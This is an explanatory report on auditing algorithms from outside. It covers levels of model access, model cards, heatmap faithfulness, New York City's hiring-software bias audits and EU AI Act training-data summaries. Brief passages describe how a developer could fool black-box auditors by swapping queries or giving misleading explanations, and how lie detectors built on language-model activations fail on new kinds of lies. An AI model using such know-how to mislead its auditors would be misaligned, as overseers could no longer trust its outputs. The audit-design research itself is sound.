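# Auditing algorithms and training data from outside, and what visual explanations prove to non-experts

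## What outside auditors examine and what a heatmap shows

Algorithm auditing is the practice of examining a computer system that makes or shapes decisions, such as who gets a job interview, and reporting whether it obeys a law, meets a standard or does what its maker promised. Many such systems run on machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples (the training data) instead of following rules a person wrote. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists seven laws and directives, one of them only proposed, that call for audits or assessments of these systems. They include New York City's law on hiring software and the European Union's AI Act. The people who must judge whether a system is lawful or fair often work outside the company that built it, and many have never trained a model. They need to know what they can examine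 and what it would prove.

In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation that typically checks something against standards set beforehand. An external auditor is a person or body, separate from a system's developer and user, who examines the system and reports on it. (Cen and Alur reserve the term for outsiders hired by the company and call regulators, journalists and non-profits "third-party" auditors. The definition here covers both groups.) A non-expert auditor is an external auditor without machine-learning training, such as a regulator's lawyer, a journalist, a clinician or an affected citizen. Evaluations called audits don't always involve an outsider. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, found that most had no external,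 independent auditor.

An audit's result depends as much on the standard applied as on the auditor. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite verdicts when nobody has settled which definition of fairness applies.

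Auditability is the extent to which a system, its data and its records let an outsider check claims about it. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency, which concerns what information is available, and explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system works. A model that nobody can explain may still be auditable if the company kept good logs and lets outsiders read them.

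### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts the access an auditor may be given into four kinds, and most of its terms have remained in use.

**Black-box access** is permission only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Anyone who types a question into ChatGPT has it. With enough queries, an auditor can measure how differently a model treats two groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how well this works by training 1,650 small classifiers, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They then trained another network, standing in for the auditor, to estimate the gap from a batch of queries and answers. Provided the auditor's network was reasonably large, bigger batches cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the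 largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, and the auditor already has the outputs.

Black-box access does not establish that the answers are genuine. A company that relays an auditor's queries could return the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 more classifiers, replacing each query with a nearby input that flipped the answer but left the model about equally confident. They scored the detector on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin toss. With only yes-or-no answers, the detector scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. The classifiers were simple, with five input features, and another method might do better, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. Still, a yes-or-no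 answer doesn't reveal which input produced it, so an auditor would more or less have to know the model already to catch the swap.

That result means the best argument for black-box audits holds only if the auditor can query the deployed system without going through the company. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least query access, because it provides evidence about the specific model people will face, much as a crash test does for a specific car. They call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. (Cen is an author of both papers.) Casper and colleagues add that even if the company is honest, a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none.

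**Grey-box access** adds some internal information, often the probability or raw score behind an answer, so an auditor can tell how close a decision came to going the other way. In the substitution experiment, the raw score alone improved detection by 0.08 on average, a small but real gain. This kind of access does not let an auditor trace the computation that led to the score, or retrain the model to see how it might behave once modified. The term is also not used consistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to an investigator who has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but none of the model's internals, which the scheme of Casper and colleagues would not class as grey-box access.

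**White-box access** is permission to inspect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). It lets an auditor examine what a model represents as well as what it does. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for pandering in them. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether the activations reveal if the user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot won't tailor its answers to the user's politics than finding no pandering in the conversations.

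Such tests can also mislead. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies from the activations of four large language models. On the kind of lie they had trained on, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the same scale with full access and the most data, but they averaged 0.67 on new kinds. Even a skilled auditor cannot tell from the weights why the developer made its choices. Cen and Alur point out that intent is a factor in assigning blame under much of American law.

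**Outside-the-box access** covers the material around the model, including training data, source code, logs, internal documents and the results of the company's own tests. It lets an auditor establish what went into a system and what its makers knew. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the formula earlier could at least have asked the company to justify it.

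However, an auditor can't tell from the training data alone how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur explain that the same data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and the settings the developer picks, and that these models may differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor who finds few women in a hiring dataset has good reason to test the model for bias, but still has to run that test to find out whether the model is biased.

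Sources disagree about who gets which kind of access. Vadlamani and colleagues assign black-box access to outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users, and grey- or white-box access to regulators. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* instead describes the typical investigator with only black-box access as an external regulator who is called in after an incident and needs the company's cooperation for anything deeper. Both can be right, because a regulator may have the legal power to demand records but not yet have received them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party assessments at the leading AI companies rely on public information and public products.

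### Documents that the developer writes

Researchers have tried to make systems easier to check through standard paperwork. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet has seven groups of questions, on why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is and is not suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar one- or two-page document for trained models, covering a model's intended uses, the data behind it and its performance for different groups. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows that the program was wrong much more often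 when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups that way.

Developers fill in both datasheets and model cards themselves. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains. When they tested their questions on product teams, the teams tended to skip the legal and ethical ones when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. According to the model card template, details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and Mitchell and colleagues write that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

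Developers have since taken up the forms unevenly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, while roughly 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that large companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 for disclosure, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Some of the drop may be due to revised criteria and the addition of new companies, but some of it occurred because a few companies stopped disclosing information they had published before.

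### How a heatmap works

Documents and fairness gaps describe a system as a whole. A person the system rejected, or a judge hearing that person's complaint, wants to know what drove one particular output, and developers often supply a heatmap to show this. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, colours each part of an input by how much it supposedly mattered to the output. The colours come from feature attribution, which is any method that gives each part of an input a number for its share in the output. For most modern models this is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one computed afterwards for a model that wasn't built to be readable.

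A very small model makes the idea concrete. Suppose a program decides whether a photograph shows a wolf, and works from three features, each measured from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present): snow in the background, a long snout, and a collar. Its score is

wolf score = 3 × snow + 1 × snout − 2 × collar

and it answers "wolf" when the score is above zero. For one photograph the features measure 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5.

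| Feature | Weight | Input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Snout | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Collar | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| **Score** | | | **2.3** |

The program answers "wolf". A heatmap of the photograph might show the snow in deep red, the snout in pale pink and the collar in blue, which marks evidence against "wolf". Anyone who sees it learns that the program mostly responds to the background. Snow here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The arithmetic confirms this, since without the snow the score is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 and the answer changes to "not a wolf".

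In this model the shares add up exactly to the score, and removing the snow lowers the score by 2.7 whatever the values for the snout and the collar. But the snow's share depends on what "removing" means. The share is 2.7 compared with no snow at all, and 3 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.5 compared with an average photograph with a snow value of 0.4. Both figures are correct, but a reader has to know which comparison the colours show.

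A neural network passes its features through many layers in which the effect of one feature depends on the others, rather than adding them up like this. The simplest such case is a score of 4 × snow × snout, which for the same photograph is 4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 2.16. Removing either the snow or the snout alone reduces the score to zero. Each feature therefore seems to account for the full 2.16, and the two shares add up to twice the score. An attribution method can split the score evenly or by some other rule, but the rule comes from the method, not the model.

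Heatmaps rest on the premise that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this the linearity assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They do not endorse it, and they note that other researchers have rightly questioned it. They say any explanation of this kind is an approximation that leaves information out, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did.

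An auditor with only black-box access can compute a heatmap by altering parts of the input and watching the output change. Casper and colleagues warn that such methods often fail to identify the features that caused the output, and that a dishonest party can exploit them to produce innocent-looking explanations of harmful decisions. With white-box access, an auditor can also use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. An auditor with neither kind of access has to rely on the heatmap the company provides.

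### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can be very plausible and entirely unfaithful, or the reverse. If the maker of the wolf program handed over a heatmap that highlighted the snout and left the snow blank, it would look right because wolves have long snouts, but it would be false. The accurate heatmap would highlight the snow and look like a mistake.

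Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspecting an explanation whether it is faithful to the model, because if they understood the model well enough to check, they would not need the explanation. Instead, they compare the explanation with their own idea of how the task should be done. Experts have this problem too, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study in which experts trusted explanations too readily. But it affects non-expert auditors most, because they have little else to go on. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it.

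Even if people make better decisions with an explanation than without it, that doesn't show that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

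Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by erasing what a heatmap marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary by task or model, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem. A journalist who suspects the wolf program could run a crude version of the test without any training in machine learning, by painting out the snow, resubmitting the photograph and seeing whether the answer changes. But that requires permission to query the program, and with only the heatmap, the journalist can judge only whether it looks right.

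## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires some employers to publish the results of bias audits of their hiring software. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. Under the law, an employer may not screen candidates with certain software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) describe New York in *Null Compliance* as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

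### What the law covers

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains what software it covers in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The software must make a prediction about a candidate or sort candidates into classes, for example by rating their technical skills or ranking their cover letters. It must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", which the department defines narrowly. Software meets this condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law doesn't cover software whose score counts for half of the decision if a recruiter's rating counts for the other half.

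The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the job must be linked to an office in the city, or the employment agency must be located there. The law covers software used in early screening as well as in the final decision, but not software that searches for people who haven't applied.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor may arrange the audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for making sure an audit took place.

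The employer must then post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and what qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the rule doesn't require employers to provide one. This makes the right to "opt out" that the law firm DLA Piper describes in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) weaker than it sounds.

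An employer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Using a tool without an audit is a violation even if the tool is unbiased. The law sets no passing score for the audit, and the department says in its guidance that employers don't have to take any specific action in response to the results. An employer can therefore publish a very poor result and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although it may be violating other laws against discrimination.

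### The calculation

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 100 men and 54 women.

men: 100 / 400 = 25%

women: 54 / 300 = 18%

impact ratio for women: 18 / 25 = 0.72

The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex, such as Black women. The calculation requires only each applicant's group and outcome, which fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that an auditor mostly needs outputs to estimate a gap between groups.

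Readers usually compare the ratio with 0.8, the "four-fifths" threshold in federal guidance on employment discrimination. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain that a ratio under 0.8 counts as adverse impact only if the gap is also statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance. The usual test divides the gap by the typical size of a chance gap. Here the tool selected 154 of 700 applicants overall, or 22%, so

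z = (0.25 − 0.18) / √(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/400 + 1/300)) ≈ 2.2

The threshold is 1.96, so this employer's result would be statistically significant. With half as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.72, but z would be about 1.6 and the result would not be significant. The city has not set a significance test for its audits, so readers of a published summary have to do this calculation themselves to know how seriously to take a low ratio.

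For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In the rule's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", the ratio for white applicants is 0.58. This method can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each score above the median, and the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers. The ratio is 1.0 even if all ten are men.

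### What pooled data hides

An audit may combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a combined audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. According to the department's guidance, the contributing employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position.

This can make a serious disparity disappear. Suppose two employers use the same tool with these results:

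| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 (women) |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 (men) |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

A woman rejected by employer A would find a published audit showing equal selection rates. Every figure in it would be correct, but she could learn nothing from it about her chances at employer A.

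Pooling two employers' data can also produce a gap that exists at neither. For example, one employer might have 300 male and 100 female applicants and select half of each group, while another has 100 male and 300 female applicants and selects a tenth of each. Together they select 160 of 400 men and 80 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.5, because more of the women applied to the more selective employer.

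Still, one reason to allow pooling is that an employer with a few dozen applicants will rarely have enough data for a significant result. Without other employers' records, its auditor would have to use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. A pooled audit would be much less misleading if it also gave the results for each employer and job.

### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, could check whether pooling hides disparities in real hiring because they obtained data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

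Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then recommended or did not recommend each applicant. The researchers treat applicants who were not recommended as rejected, because positions drew 2,404 applications on average and a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those applicants.

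Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers also report a ratio averaged across positions, which is 0.84. Both ratios are above the threshold. The researchers then tested each position separately, using only those where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Recommended overall | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
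|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The researchers tested hundreds of positions, so they applied a standard correction for those that would cross the threshold by chance. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises to 17.6%. If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Grouping positions into broad occupations, such as management or sales, again hid nearly all of the adverse impact.

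The vendor's researchers had earlier published the pooled figures and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under American employment law. The company also says it tries to remove bias from each model before use. Outside researchers supported that claim in a study that pymetrics funded, finding that the seven models they inspected had to meet a limit on adverse impact during training. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model may treat groups evenly in its training data but unevenly among later applicants.

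The study is strong evidence that pooled ratios can hide disparities in real hiring. It doesn't show that any tool passed a Local Law 144 audit while disadvantaging Black applicants, because the records end before the city began to enforce the law and cover employers around the world. News coverage has sometimes blurred this. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, also gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, when they are shares of applications. (The shares of applicants are higher, at 31% of Black and 19% of Asian applicants.)

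Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation but is not automatically illegal. The researchers could not tell whether pymetrics had a fairer model that would have served the employers equally well. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers expect their count of affected people and positions to be too low. That seems right, but the ratios could be off in either direction if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

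The records also show a harm that an impact ratio can't measure, because the ratio compares groups rather than individuals. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or roughly 20 people, got no recommendations. That is a small group, but at every number of applications the researchers examined, total rejection was more common than it would be if the decisions were independent. To see whether these applicants were unsuited to the work, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample through 495 of its models. Everyone in the sample got at least 52 recommendations. Some applicants therefore seem to have been rejected everywhere they applied because similar models repeatedly evaluated the same game results.

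The team could do all this because pymetrics agreed to hand over its records, a form of outside-the-box access. The company had 30 days to review the paper and could demand that confidential information be removed, but it could not block the findings. The agreement also barred the researchers from sharing the data, and their access ended on 31 December 2025, so anyone who wants to repeat the analysis needs a new agreement with the company. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to sign one, and suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

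Unlike the public, an employer can calculate the ratio for each of its own jobs if it collects demographic data. It also has a legal reason to do so. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Dunham that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". But vendors may also be liable. In a lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, a federal judge has ruled that the company can count as an employer under federal anti-discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do.

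### Employers that publish nothing

Even a pooled audit is useful only if the employer posts it. In the study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators acted as job applicants and looked for the documents that 391 employers should have posted if the law applied to them. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't show how many employers are violating the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may use it in a way that falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", since outsiders can't tell which explanation applies. To find out, an investigator would have to know which tools the employer uses and how much weight each one carries in its decisions, but the law doesn't require employers to publish that information if they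 have concluded that they aren't covered.

*New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), a news item from the state's society of accountants (NYSSCPA), quotes Ben Fichter, whose firm ConductorAI has audited tools for a few dozen vendors. Fichter said many employers argue that their tool isn't covered because it doesn't entirely replace human judgement. That is a poor reading of the rule, which also covers a tool that is given more weight than any other criterion. But a company has a sound case if it gives its software slightly less weight than a recruiter's opinion, and an outsider can't check whether it does.

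Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit to themselves. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers thought lawyers might advise a client that breaking Local Law 144 was less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. If so, the published audits will tend to be the favourable ones, and they won't be a fair sample of the tools in use.

### The Comptroller's audit

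In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

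The figure of 17 counts potential violations, not companies. Still, the contrast suggests that a careful reader can find a good deal in a published summary without access to the software. The department could have read more carefully, but according to DLA Piper, it did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it decided whether a company had complied. All 32 companies had published something, so the exercise did not cover the much larger number that had not.

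The city relied mostly on complaints about hiring software. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department responsible for handling them. In one case, the caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Few real complaints arrived, and the Comptroller criticised the department for not finding out why. One reason may be that the department asks complainants to give the name and type of the tool. Applicants who never received a notice are unlikely to know either, or even to know that software was involved, so employers with worse disclosure are less likely to attract complaints.

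The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point carries little weight because the department had done little to look for violations. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

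Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert to clients, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. It advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October report in a newspaper for city workers, also describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City Council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, through *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

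Tougher enforcement could lead more employers to publish summaries and correct some of the faulty ones. It would not by itself fix the problem of pooled data, because an employer that publishes a pooled ratio is following the rule. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position, and they note that the city's guidance on Local Law 144 does not address the difference between pooled and separate measurement.

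## The European Union's public summaries of AI training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (ones that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This requirement also applies to providers of free and open-source models.

The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, supplies a template for the summaries. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the aim is to help people exercise their legal rights. It lists copyright holders first, followed by people whose personal data a company has used, researchers, and businesses that build on the models.

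The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The think tank Open Future warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, but it can now order corrections and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

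### The template

| Field | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Data types and sizes | Whether it used text, images, audio or video, and one of three size ranges for each | Exact sizes, and how much came from each source |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one (over 3% of the public data of its type) | Names of smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data | Who granted the licences and for which works |
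| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
| Crawled websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
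| Synthetic data | Names of the AI models on the market that generated it, and information about any others | How much it used |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it avoided or removed such content | Details of its methods |

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Providers must also describe how they respect opt-outs, which are notices from rightsholders forbidding data mining of their work.

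The size ranges are very broad. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so one dataset in it may be 10,000 times the size of another. The Commission chose broad ranges, and left out the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets. It relied on a passage in the Act's preamble under which a summary should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed".

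The Commission requires little disclosure about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the licence and already know about it. That is reasonable for a publisher that signed a contract, but less so for an author whose work a publisher or collecting society licensed in bulk, since the author may never have seen the agreement.

The rule on domains also leaves out many small sites. A large company that crawls two million domains must list the 200,000 from which it took the most content, while a start-up that crawls the same number may list just 1,000. A personal website with a few dozen pages is unlikely to appear on either list. The Commission recommends but does not require that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

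The list covers only websites that the company crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. If the company downloaded a ready-made copy of the web, that copy counts as a public dataset, and it doesn't have to list any of the domains in that copy.

### How researchers grade the summaries

The Commission did not explain how a reader could judge whether a summary was good enough. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz proposed a method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla.

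The researchers divided the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives contact details. Each answer earns 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly so and 0 if not. They multiply each answer's points by a weight from 1 to 25, which reflects their own judgement of how much the information matters (*Methodology*, 2026). The score is the weighted total as a percentage of the maximum. For example, if a section had only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a provider that sufficiently answered only the first would score 25/26, or 96%, while one that sufficiently answered only the second would score 4%.

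Every summary gets two scores. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measures whether the intended readers can access it and understand it well enough to act. A score of 95% or more earns an A+, 50% earns a C, and anything under 25% earns an F.

In January 2026 the researchers looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They found none from these companies, but found five documents from other providers.

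| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as a summary under the AI Act, but the researchers included it because its structure resembled the template. Microsoft answered the yes-or-no question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

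The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, which differs somewhat from how much a reader can learn. Bria AI got an A for usefulness, but it trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires hardly any detail, so a photographer may still be unable to find out whether Bria used a particular picture. The researchers also treated optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that went beyond the minimum, so a mediocre grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

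A more serious limitation is that Blankvoort and colleagues assume that what a provider writes is true unless the summary contradicts itself, so a false summary could earn an A+. They had little choice, because they had no access to the data. The scoring may also be less reliable than it looks. The researchers recorded no disagreements, but one of them scored each summary and the other checked the result, which is a weaker test than two people scoring separately.

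### How companies and the AI Office responded

When the news outlet Euractiv asked about the missing summaries in January, Google and OpenAI said they were working on understanding the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral did not reply. The researchers contacted the four providers that had clearly published a summary, but only the Apertus team had responded by the time they wrote their paper. It accepted the faults the researchers had found and promised to take them into account next time.

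In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future suggested that each large company was waiting for another to go first, and that none wanted to admit how far they all relied on the same public data. This is a guess about motives, but later events fit the first part. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more providers had published by 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its powers. By 2 December, the count on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page had reached 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded. The prospect of fines seems to have led more providers to publish than a year of legal duty without fines had.

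The lab also listed 46 models, 14 of them from Google, that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. The list is preliminary, and, as with New York's missing audit reports, outsiders can't be sure why a document is missing. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission may be lawful if Sol is a version of Luna, but outsiders don't know whether it is. The lab may also have missed some summaries, since it found several others more or less by accident, and OpenAI had linked its own from a general help page. In *Recommendations* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues propose that the AI Office host all the summaries on one website.

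Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta has a D+ for usefulness, while those from Google and Mistral have a C. The seven summaries with an A+ come from four much smaller providers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has launched a tool for complaints. The lab, citing Euractiv, adds that the office is investigating whether the summaries comply. The office can demand documents and test models, but the Commission has said that it will not check whether a company used specific works.

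### Apertus and GPT-6 Astra

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, the successor to the model that did best in January. The summary has a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

| Field | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
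|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | 18, each with a name, link and licence | "Common Crawl", with no link or version |
| Licensed data | None | Neither "yes" nor "no" ticked; mentions partnerships that "may include" access to archives |
| Other private datasets | None | Yes, from unnamed third parties |
| Crawlers | Yes, with no details | GPTBot, collecting from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
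| Crawled domains | None listed | Kinds of site, with no names |
| User data | None | From ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | Yes, with no details | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models |
| Illegal content | A filter for toxic text, with a link to the data that trained it | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and automated filters |

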